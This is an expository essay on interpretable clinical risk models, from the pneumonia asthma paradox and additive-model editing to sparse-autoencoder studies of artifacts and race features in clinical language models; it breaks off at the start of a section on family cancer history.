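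Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, according to Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. Treating low-risk patients at home would have saved money and spared them the dangers of a hospital stay. To find these patients, the study compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods for predicting death. One of its datasets recorded 46 features (such as age, medical history, vital signs and laboratory results) for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. All of them were inpatients, so the data could not show what happens to similar patients treated at home.

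One of the methods, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one dataset, their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have fixed that, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but could not find out what else the networks had got wrong. If doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression over the networks for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the team could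 correct it by changing one weight.

### A curve for every feature

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that was about as accurate as the old networks. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ sets the average risk, and each function turns one feature's value into a score. In logistic regression, every function is a straight line whose slope is the feature's weight. An additive model allows any curve, so the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. A yes-or-no feature such as asthma needs only two scores.

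The effect of one feature can depend on another. For example, the youngest adults had the highest risk among people with cancer, whereas risk rose with age among people without cancer. Separate scores for age and cancer can't reproduce this pattern. Caruana and colleagues used a version called a GA²M, which adds functions of two features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). A reader can view each of these functions as a coloured grid.

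The training procedure builds each curve from small decision trees that each use a single feature. It then searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors, and here it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Repeating the process on 100 random resamples of the patients gives error bars for every curve.

The pneumonia model therefore consists of 56 graphs, and a clinician can work out any prediction from them. The score starts at −2.2, which corresponds to an average risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other scores are all zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. *DNAMite* (2024), which applies similar models to survival times, defines a "glass-box" model as one that a collection of simple plots can describe completely. Attributions for a neural network, by contrast, only approximate what the network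 does.

Caruana and colleagues compared AUROCs on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

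The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M.

The readmission model is much harder to read because it has more than 4,400 terms. Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients instead of going through the graphs. Many of its strongest terms count earlier hospital visits. Risk generally rose with the number of visits, but it was lower for people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year. Many of them were dialysis patients, who see clinicians every week.

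### Other odd terms

The pneumonia graphs showed the asthma effect again, along with others that the rule learner had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later fitted additive models to the same data and estimated the size of these effects in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. In their models, chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For someone with a 10% risk, a 20% reduction in the odds means a risk of 8.2%. People often add heart disease to this list, but that example comes from Caruana's later talks.

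Other graphs showed how staff had recorded the data. Patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, had a lower risk, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. Staff had apparently treated these rates as normal, and the dataset stored them as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

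### Why asthma looked protective

Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. They give no figures for this. In the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) more cautiously described this as what the project's doctors thought had probably happened.

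In the talk, Caruana also introduced the care-seeking explanation, suggesting that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and see a doctor sooner when it gets worse. In the 2015 paper, he and his colleagues had mentioned earlier care only as a suspected explanation for the results on lung disease and chest pain. The 46 features include neither intensive care nor the time since the first symptom, so the model can't show which explanation is right.

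Which explanation is right matters to anyone deciding whether to send a patient home. Suppose that on an ordinary ward 25% of asthmatic patients and 12% of others would die, and that intensive care cuts these figures to 6% and 5%. If 90% of the asthmatic patients and 20% of the others get intensive care, 7.9% and 10.6% die. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the asthmatic patients as safer, and a doctor who sends them home on that basis takes away the intensive care that protected them. If they instead did better because they arrived earlier, with less advanced pneumonia, they would keep some of that advantage at home.

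Selective hospital admission could produce the same pattern without any difference in treatment or timing. In a hypothetical example, 100 people with asthma and 100 without it all have pneumonia. In each group, 40 cases are severe, with a 20% risk of death, and 60 are mild, with a 2% risk. Doctors send home half of the people with mild cases and no asthma, and admit everyone else. Among the patients in hospital, 9.2% of those with asthma die, compared with 12.3% of the others. Adjusting for severity would shrink this gap, but only as far as the 46 features capture severity. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) proposes a similar explanation for an intensive care model in which AIDS lowered the predicted risk of death. It suggests that a patient admitted for AIDS was probably not admitted for something more dangerous.

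Later studies of asthma have had mixed results. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues followed 4,079 people with pneumonia and found similar mortality with and without asthma, although those with asthma were nine years younger on average. Only 139 patients had asthma, too few to rule out a 20% difference in the odds of death. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish COVID-19 patients, found 22% lower odds of death with asthma, so the link between asthma and lower mortality is not unique to American hospitals in the 1980s.

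*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* separates stable asthma from acute attacks, which the pneumonia data combine. Among people with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had 0.57 times the odds of dying in intensive care, while those having an acute attack had 4.01 times the odds (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 11.97). Faster admission to intensive care can't fully explain the lower odds for stable asthma, since all of these patients were critically ill. But doctors may have admitted people with asthma when they were less sick.

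Comparing hospitals would help show whether intensive care caused the effect. If it did, asthma should look less protective in hospitals that send fewer asthmatic patients to intensive care. Recording when symptoms began would test the care-seeking explanation directly.

The model can still be right for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should use the asthma effect, because people with asthma will still receive that care.

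### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment can also distort how risk appears to vary with a single measurement. Suppose that risk rises steadily with a laboratory value, and doctors start treatment at 150. Treated patients at 151 do better than untreated patients at 149, so the recorded risk drops at 150 even though the risk without treatment keeps rising.

Lengerich and colleagues searched for such effects in the pneumonia data and in three intensive care datasets from one Boston hospital. The three datasets contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span about three decades. For each possible jump, they tested whether the curve with the jump fitted the outcomes better than a straight line across the gap. They also looked for peaks, where risk rises and then falls, but ignored dips, because the lowest point of a curve is usually the healthy range.

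| Measurement | Data | Recorded risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps as pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia | Rises steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat to 80 |
| Sodium | All three intensive care datasets | Rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 |
| Creatinine (a sign of kidney failure) | Newest intensive care dataset | Peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply |

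Patients with sodium above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, the edge of the normal range. A model trained on these data would therefore give low priority to some of the people who most need treatment.

The newest dataset also records treatments, which provide some evidence for the explanation. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where risk fell. The evidence for creatinine is less clear. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL, where risk was highest, and again at 6 mg/dL. Some patients with very high creatinine may also have been on regular dialysis for years, and their levels are less alarming than a sudden rise to 4 mg/dL in someone with previously healthy kidneys. Lengerich and colleagues say that proving a causal link would take prospective studies.

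In the later datasets, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 faded, the jump at 80 remained, and the reversal for creatinine grew stronger. A model can therefore become outdated when treatment improves, even if the disease and the patients stay the same.

Small bumps may be noise, especially where there are few patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the drop in pneumonia risk after age 100 was noise. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way to calculate confidence intervals for the curves in a popular version of these models. The intervals help show which bumps are real, but a narrow interval around the asthma effect would not reveal its cause.

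### Editing by hand

The model adds its terms together, so a person can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a model-editing tool called GAM Changer and worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero, smoothed a sudden rise in risk around age 86, and raised the risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The last edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000, and the tool showed that a disproportionate number of them were women.

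Setting asthma's effect in the model to zero is a compromise. Caruana and colleagues believe that people with asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care, but data from inpatients can't show how much higher, so anyone who redraws the graph has to get that number from another source.

Deleting a term also leaves correlated terms unchanged. By Lengerich and colleagues' estimates, a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease has 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.66 times the usual odds of death. Without the asthma term, the patient still has 0.82 times the usual odds. Part of an effect can also be in a term for a pair of features, as Caruana (2017) shows in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, so an editor has to check those terms too. He nevertheless advises developers to keep suspect features during training and edit them afterwards. If they remove asthma beforehand,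 related features can absorb its effect, and nobody will see the problem.

Accuracy on test data is a poor guide to whether an edit to the model is right. The asthmatic patients in the test set received the same protective care as those in the training set, so the unedited model scores well by predicting that they will survive. Correcting the asthma term can lower measured accuracy while making the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

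Editing a model leaves a lot to the editor's judgement. Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model. One worried that people could add any relationship they liked, and another preferred to retrain the model until it learned the expected trends. The seven also disagreed about whether to correct the same curve. In a second medical example, a physician edited a model of sepsis in children to smooth out dips in predicted risk at high temperatures. The edits could not correct the label, which recorded whether a child had received treatment for sepsis.

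The more basic objection is that a readable model shows a pattern but not its cause. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge this, listing overfitting, correlation with other features, and retirement or a change of insurance among the possible reasons for a jump in risk after age 65. The asthma effect attracted attention because it was the opposite of what one would expect. A care-seeking feature is much easier to miss when it shifts risk in the expected direction, as a relative's presence may in a dementia model.

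### Readable models built with AI

Recent work makes readable models easier to produce. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a method that turns boosted trees into a table of points that a clinician can add up by hand. However, the table can still give asthma a negative number of points if the training data contain the asthma pattern.

In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search clinical notes for yes-or-no questions that predict an outcome. A team of clinicians and data scientists reviewed the resulting model after each round. For brain injury in children, the first five-question model had an AUROC of 0.92. One question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score for consciousness. The answer reflected how staff wrote notes. Another question was about bleeding in the brain, which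 doctors usually know about only after a scan. After the team removed patients whose diagnosis or scan results were already in the notes, the same model had an AUROC of 0.88.

In the second round, a normal coma score appeared to raise the risk of brain injury, so the team then accepted only questions whose weights had the sign the AI agent expected. The same rule would have kept the asthma effect out of the pneumonia model, but it would also have hidden the warning Caruana wanted developers to see.

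The third model looked sensible to the clinicians and had an AUROC of 0.90, but testing it separately at the two hospital campuses revealed AUROCs of 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other. Its strongest feature, loss of consciousness, distinguished cases well only at the first campus, a trauma centre that receives more serious injuries and supplied three-quarters of the patients. Giving the two campuses equal weight in training raised the lower AUROC to 0.86.

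## Discharge notes: finding unwanted text features with sparse autoencoders

A clinician can read the pneumonia model because each of its 46 features is a separate, named quantity with its own graph. A discharge note, the summary that hospital staff write when a patient leaves, has no such list of features. A developer can treat every word as a feature and give it a weight in a logistic regression, but that model scores "chest pain" and "no chest pain" almost the same. Neural language models handle such phrases better because they use context, but this also means that they have no fixed weight for each word that a clinician could read.

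ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on hospital notes, splits a note into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Each of its twelve layers recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it. So in the upper layers, "intact" has one vector in a sentence about attention and another in a sentence about stitches, and the two can push a prediction in opposite directions. Each of the 768 positions in a vector usually helps to represent several unrelated things.

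Attribution methods can mark the words that influenced a prediction. But *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) argues that this shows only where in the note the evidence is, not what concept the model detected there.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form:

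z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is a token's vector, and training sets the values of every W and b. The first line is the encoder, which calculates a strength for each latent, or unit, of the SAE. ReLU sets any negative strengths to zero, and the top-K rule keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's fixed direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x̂ − x‖², the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. Training uses no diagnoses or outcomes. Some SAEs replace the top-K rule with a penalty on the sum of the strengths, much like the LASSO penalty in the British dementia model.

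An SAE has more latents than the vector has numbers but uses only a few at a time, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses data by having fewer latents than numbers. The reasoning is that a hospital's notes cover thousands of topics while any one phrase concerns only a handful, so latents that each represent one topic should rebuild the vectors well. Mu and Chen trained their SAEs on 200,000 notes. Each SAE has 8,192 latents, of which 64 can be active for any token.

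Researchers label a latent by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking a language model what the passages have in common. The label depends heavily on which texts the passages come from. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used published SAEs whose labels came from general text. One latent was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge notes it was active on heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, was active on words such as "bypass". A third, labelled as stock management, covered scheduling, communication and discharge, which makes it a care-process feature despite its label.

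### CAST: suppressing artifacts during training

Mu and Chen's method, Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), uses an SAE to stop a model from learning to rely on the formatting of notes. They tested it on 49,832 discharge notes for intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. The task was to predict death within 30 days of discharge, which followed about 1,830 of the stays (3.7%). The death records come from a registry, so the label does not depend on whether a patient came back to the hospital.

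CAST uses labels from a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to decide which latents to suppress. In each of three runs per latent, the model received the ten passages that activated the latent most, wrote a description, assigned one of seven categories and labeled the concept as related or unrelated to 30-day mortality. CAST suppresses a latent only if all three runs labeled it a formatting or de-identification artifact and unrelated to mortality. De-identification artifacts are the placeholders that replace names and dates to protect patients' privacy. About half of the latents that at least one run had labeled an artifact met this test.

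CAST then subtracts the suppressed latents from each token's vector at a chosen layer:

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ dⱼ

Here hₜ is the vector of token t, zₜⱼ is the strength of latent j at that token, dⱼ is the latent's direction, and the sum runs over the suppressed latents. For example, if a token's vector is (3, 2) and a suppressed latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, CAST subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (1.8, 0.4). The layers up to this point stay frozen, and the layers above it are trained to predict death from the edited vectors.

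Subtraction leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It therefore preserves clinical information that the SAE missed, but also any remaining trace of the artifacts.

A separate formula estimates how much each remaining latent contributes to a prediction:

Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ (∇ₜs · dⱼ)

Here s is the predicted log odds of death, and ∇ₜs is its gradient, which describes how s responds to small changes in token t's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the latent's direction gives the change in s per unit of the latent's strength. If that change is 0.1 and the latent is active at only one token, with a strength of 2, its attribution is 0.2, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of death by 1.22.

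The result approximates the effect of removing the latent. In 30 notes, it ranked the latents almost exactly as removal did (a rank correlation of 0.976), although the estimated effect sizes were off by 38% on average. Averaging a latent's attribution over all the notes in which it is active extends the inspection to the whole dataset.

### Accuracy with and without the artifacts

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the visible artifacts from the text beforehand. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the same upper layers on unedited vectors. They used ClinicalBERT, which reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which reads up to 4,096. In the table, "nested" means an SAE whose smaller groups of latents must capture broad concepts while larger groups add detail.

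| AUROC | Plain fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, top-K SAE | CAST, nested SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST's biggest gain was with ClinicalBERT at layer 11, but deleting the artifacts from the text did nearly as well. The difference of 0.003 is negligible because the test set contains only about 270 deaths. With the Longformer at layer 8, CAST did not improve AUROC. The gain over plain fine-tuning was statistically significant for four of the eight CAST models in the table. Those tests account for random variation in which patients ended up in the test set but not for random variation in training, because Mu and Chen trained each model with a single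 random seed.

Higher accuracy is also an odd result for a method that removes shortcuts, because removing a shortcut should lower accuracy on test notes from the same hospital, just as correcting the asthma term can for the pneumonia model. Where AUROC rose, the suppressed latents more likely represented noise that the model had overfitted to, which happens easily with so few deaths. The Longformer's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02 when artifacts were deleted, which looks more like the loss of a shortcut. But headings and line breaks also help a model tell a list of symptoms from a list of medicines, so AUROC may have fallen only because the notes had become harder to interpret.

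CAST's effect on performance depends on which latents it suppresses. ClinicalBERT performed better when Mu and Chen blocked a set of artifact latents, and worse when they blocked an equal number of latents labelled as related to mortality.

Calibration improved in most of the models, though it was very poor to begin with. The Longformer's predicted risks at layer 8 were off by an average of 33 percentage points with plain fine-tuning and by 22 to 24 points with CAST, in a population where fewer than 4% died. One likely reason for the large errors is that training weighted each death about 27 times as heavily as each survival.

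Mu and Chen's main reason for developing CAST was that models relying on templates may fail in other hospitals, but they had no other hospital to test it on. They tried the models on 42,548 older notes, from 2001 to 2012, and the results were similar. AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.842 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11 and fell from 0.850 to 0.843 for the Longformer at layer 8. These notes come from the same Boston hospital, and Mu and Chen don't count them as a test of transfer. The two collections also overlap in time, so some patients may be in both.

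### What the trained model still relied on

The attributions show which latents changed ClinicalBERT's predictions most after the suppression. The table lists seven of the largest attributions at layer 11. They come from models with two types of SAE, top-K and a variant that applies the top-K rule across a whole batch of inputs.

| Label | Average attribution | Odds of death multiplied by | Sample passage |
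|---|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen | +0.21 | 1.23 | Normal findings from an abdominal examination |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | 1.20 | Palliative chemotherapy |
| COPD exacerbation | +0.15 | 1.16 | High temperature, worsening pain, drainage |
| Improvement of clinical conditions | +0.09 | 1.09 | An area on the buttocks that has improved |
| Major surgical or invasive procedures | −0.12 | 0.89 | The heading "major surgical or invasive procedure" |
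| Discharge mentions | −0.18 | 0.84 | – |
| Walking independently | −0.29 | 0.75 | "Activity status: ambulatory - independent" |

Mu and Chen consider the main factors clinically plausible, and palliative care and independent walking certainly are. But their sample passages cast doubt on several other labels. The passage for the latent labeled COPD, a chronic lung disease, reads like standard advice on when to phone the surgeon after an operation. The "improvement" latent seems to be about pressure sores, which people get when they are too ill to move, and that would explain why it raises the predicted risk. A soft abdomen is a normal finding, so its large upward effect is hard to explain unless doctors examine the abdomen more often, or describe it in more detail, when a patient is seriously ill. These readings rest on one passage per latent, and confirming them would require reading a larger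 sample.

The latent for surgical procedures seems to be active on a heading in the hospital's template, which is the kind of artifact CAST was designed to remove. CAST evidently missed it because the language model classified the heading as clinical content. Independent walking is a good sign that a patient will survive, but this feature also comes from a standard line in the template. In a hospital whose notes lack that line, the prediction model might lose its strongest predictor of survival.

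Mu and Chen do not explain why "discharge mentions" lowers the risk. Every note in the dataset is a discharge note, so the label is not very informative. The latent may be active when a patient goes home instead of to a nursing facility, which would be real evidence of better health. It may also be active on routine discharge instructions, which would make it a care-process feature. Comparing where patients went when the latent was strongly or weakly active would help distinguish these explanations.

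Nothing in CAST would stop a care-seeking feature. The language model could choose from seven categories: clinical, formatting, de-identification, temporal, demographic, structural marker and other. It would probably put a latent for "daughter at bedside" under clinical, demographic or other, none of which CAST suppresses. The mortality condition also spares the 77% to 80% of ClinicalBERT's latents that the language model judged to be related to mortality. Adding a category for care-seeking would help only a little, since ten passages that mention a daughter can't show whether she came because her father was getting worse. The word "informant" in the American dementia model presents the same difficulty.

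Formatting is also harder to separate from content than the categories suggest. One of the suppressed latents responds to semicolons. Its sample passage, which includes "asking app questions" and "loving", appears to be a nurse's note about visiting relatives. If nurses at this hospital used semicolons mainly in such notes, suppressing the latent would also remove some information about which patients had family at the bedside.

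The three labelling runs agreed unanimously on whether a latent was an artifact for 88% to 93% of latents. But all three used the same language model and the same ten passages, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Mu and Chen recommend that clinicians check the labels, and that experts review the suppressed latents in case they carry valid clinical or demographic information.

### Discovering unknown features and acting on known ones

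CAST uses an SAE to find artifacts that nobody had listed and then to control them. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are much better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Their paper responds to a series of poor results that had made researchers sceptical of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, had given SAE research a lower priority.

The poor results that Peng and colleagues discuss all involve concepts researchers had chosen beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on SAE latents did no better than one trained directly on the language model's vectors, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language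 model, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at getting a model to write about a given concept. A third study tried to make a model forget biosecurity knowledge and also had disappointing results.

Peng and colleagues think these failures have simple causes. An SAE rebuilds a vector imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the vector, which puts a classifier that uses them at a disadvantage. Steering a model through SAE latents is judged against giving it plain instructions, which developers train models to follow.

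SAEs have done better when the researcher doesn't know the answer in advance. Movva and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful.

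Mistakes matter less in this kind of work because, once a concept has a name, researchers can label the texts for it directly and check whether it predicts the outcome. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, though it would make a poor detector.

By this argument, an SAE is useful for finding text features that nobody had thought to check, such as a template heading or a line about walking. It is the wrong tool for checking whether a mortality model relies on mentions of relatives, because a researcher who already suspects this can search the notes for words such as "daughter", or have a language model label the notes, and compare the predictions. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find illegitimate features in health care models, but they do not test the idea. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider control the more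 important problem, and that newer methods have had some success with known concepts.

The CAST results only partly support Peng and colleagues' argument. With ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting known artifacts from the text worked about as well as suppressing latents, as they would expect. In the other three comparisons, suppression did better, possibly because it removes only part of a heading's effect on the vectors, while deletion removes the heading completely.

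### Race latents: better at detection than at control

Ahsan and Wallace tried using the same SAE latents for both detection and control in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They took discharge notes from patients who identified as Black or white and trained a logistic regression to predict race from each latent's highest value in the note. Although only 4.3% of the notes mention race, the single most predictive latent reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

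In both models this latent was active on phrases such as "African American". In discharge notes it was also active on mentions of conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and fights with the police. Peng and colleagues have this kind of discovery in mind. Deleting the word "Black" from the notes would not remove these associations, just as leaving race out of the cost score did not stop it from underrating Black patients.

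To test whether the latent affects what the models write, Ahsan and Wallace gave them 500 summaries of hospital stays, raised the latent's strength, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Raising the latents for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason.

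Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race, which is doubtful because the latent is also active on gunshot wounds and fights. Raising it may have added the idea of violence directly. For other questions, they ran a cleaner test by writing "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes. The answers differed significantly in all five comparisons, but by much less. The largest difference was a roughly 1.7-fold increase in the odds of answering that a patient was at risk of uterine fibroids. In questions about pain relief, the larger model was less likely to give it to Black patients, while the smaller model was more likely to.

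Control worked when the task was simple. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | No intervention | Prompt against stereotypes | Race latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

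Setting race-related latents to zero mostly failed when the models answered questions about actual notes or detailed medical cases. Zeroing seven latents in the smaller model, or nine in the larger one, changed the balance between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. It slightly narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in two of the five comparisons and made no difference in the other three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four comparisons but overcorrected in the fifth.

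Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, information about race is spread over many latents and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing all of it would also remove legitimate information about the patient. Care-seeking could pose the same problem, because a relative's presence, missed appointments and frequent visits are all associated with illness. CAST might work better, since it removes latents before the upper layers have learned the task, whereas Ahsan and Wallace intervened in finished models. Nobody can tell from these two studies whether it does, because they use different models, tasks and latents.

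### Sparse autoencoders on health-record models

Some newer models read the structured data in a health record instead of the notes. They treat a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin, and learn from it much as a language model learns from text. An SAE trained on such a model could in principle find a latent for how often a patient sees a doctor or which hospital the data came from. Three studies from 2026 apply SAEs to health-record data. None of the latents they highlight tracks the number of visits, the source of the data or the general use of care, but several reflect what clinicians did.

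*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters. At the input, 46% of the latents responded to only one type of event. By layer 6, a typical latent responded to about 30 types. The best single predictor of death was a latent that combined high troponin with a high white cell count. Another latent combined benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the usual drugs for sedating patients on ventilators. A third combined a high white cell count with antibiotics and other treatment. The drugs in these latents are care-process features because they record what doctors chose to give.

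Only 21% of the latents at layer 6 reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE with different random seeds, so these latents are not a stable list. On American intensive care data, the latents predicted death with an AUROC of 0.997 from the whole stay but only 0.836 from the first 48 hours. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage from events near the end of a stay, such as orders for comfort care. In the first 48 hours, simple counts of events did better than the latents (0.864), and the model's own vectors did better still (0.914), which fits Peng and colleagues' point about lost information. The methods also list a comparison that uses only the length of each patient's sequence, which would give a rough idea of how well the amount of care alone predicts death, but the results tables do not include it.

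*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE for the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each latent covers a few of about 130 clinical variables during certain periods of the stay. The latents linked to a high risk of death include ones for respiratory failure and for shock that needs drugs to maintain blood pressure. Four clinicians rated 30 of the latents' labels, with averages of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5.

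The SAE's design makes its latents more likely to look clinical, because training rewards each latent for concentrating on one organ system, such as the kidneys or the lungs. Without the parts of the design that shape latents by time and organ system, a measure of how well latents kept to one system fell from 92% to 37%. A latent for "staff are measuring everything more often" would involve all the systems, so this SAE would be unlikely to form it.

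How often staff take measurements can still affect the latents that do form, because a latent's strength at any hour depends on which of its variables had been measured. A latent for respiratory failure may therefore partly record how often nurses drew blood to check oxygen levels. Agniel and colleagues' results on the timing of blood tests suggest that this effect could be large. Comparing each latent with the number of measurements in the same hours would show its size.

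The clearest hints of care-process latents come from *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which applied SAEs to three kinds of data from patients who had an abdominal CT scan: the images, the radiologists' reports and laboratory histories. The team tested 4,285 latents against 141 diagnoses recorded one to four years later and found 4,463 significant associations, involving 397 latents. Two of these latents, based on electrocardiogram measurements, were associated with later heart problems, but Holland and colleagues caution that they may reflect testing by doctors who already suspected heart disease. When the team chose latents to compare with published risk markers, they left out those that mainly reflected treatment or workflow, such as one for pacemakers.

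The labels in this study are diagnosis codes, so they also depend on recording practices. A latent for metastatic cancer had 32 associations with later diagnoses. Of these, 25 were replicated in other patients at the same hospital and 26 at a second hospital, but none were at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues suspect that differences in coding explain this.

One image latent was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, from every group of diseases, and nobody knows what it represents. In a small sample of scans, it depended mostly on the area around the liver, spleen and duodenum. Holland and colleagues think it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease. It may instead partly mark people who receive a lot of medical care, a possibility they do not raise. It is correlated with previous gallbladder removal, and people who see doctors frequently tend to accumulate diagnoses of every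 kind.

After the researchers adjusted for other latents and for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and alcohol, 52 of the 96 associations remained. Most of the 96 also replicated at the other hospitals, but that would be expected under either explanation. The adjustment did not include the number of visits. Adding visits from the year before the scan would show how many of the 52 depend on contact with doctors.

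## Family history of cancer: the same entry means less for patients with less access to care

People whose parents or siblings had colorectal cancer are more likely to get it themselves, so doctors often advise them to start screening early. A health record may list "no family history" because the patient's relatives never had the cancer, which would suggest lower inherited risk, or because they never saw a doctor who could diagnose it. The entry therefore resembles a care-seeking feature, except that it reflects whether the patient's relatives sought care.

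### How a relative's cancer goes missing

A mother's colon cancer appears in her son's record only if a doctor diagnosed it, the family talked about it, a clinician asked the son and someone entered his answer. If she died at home of an illness that nobody investigated, he can truthfully answer that no relative was ever diagnosed with cancer. His record then shows the same "no" as the record of a man whose mother had a clear colonoscopy at 70.

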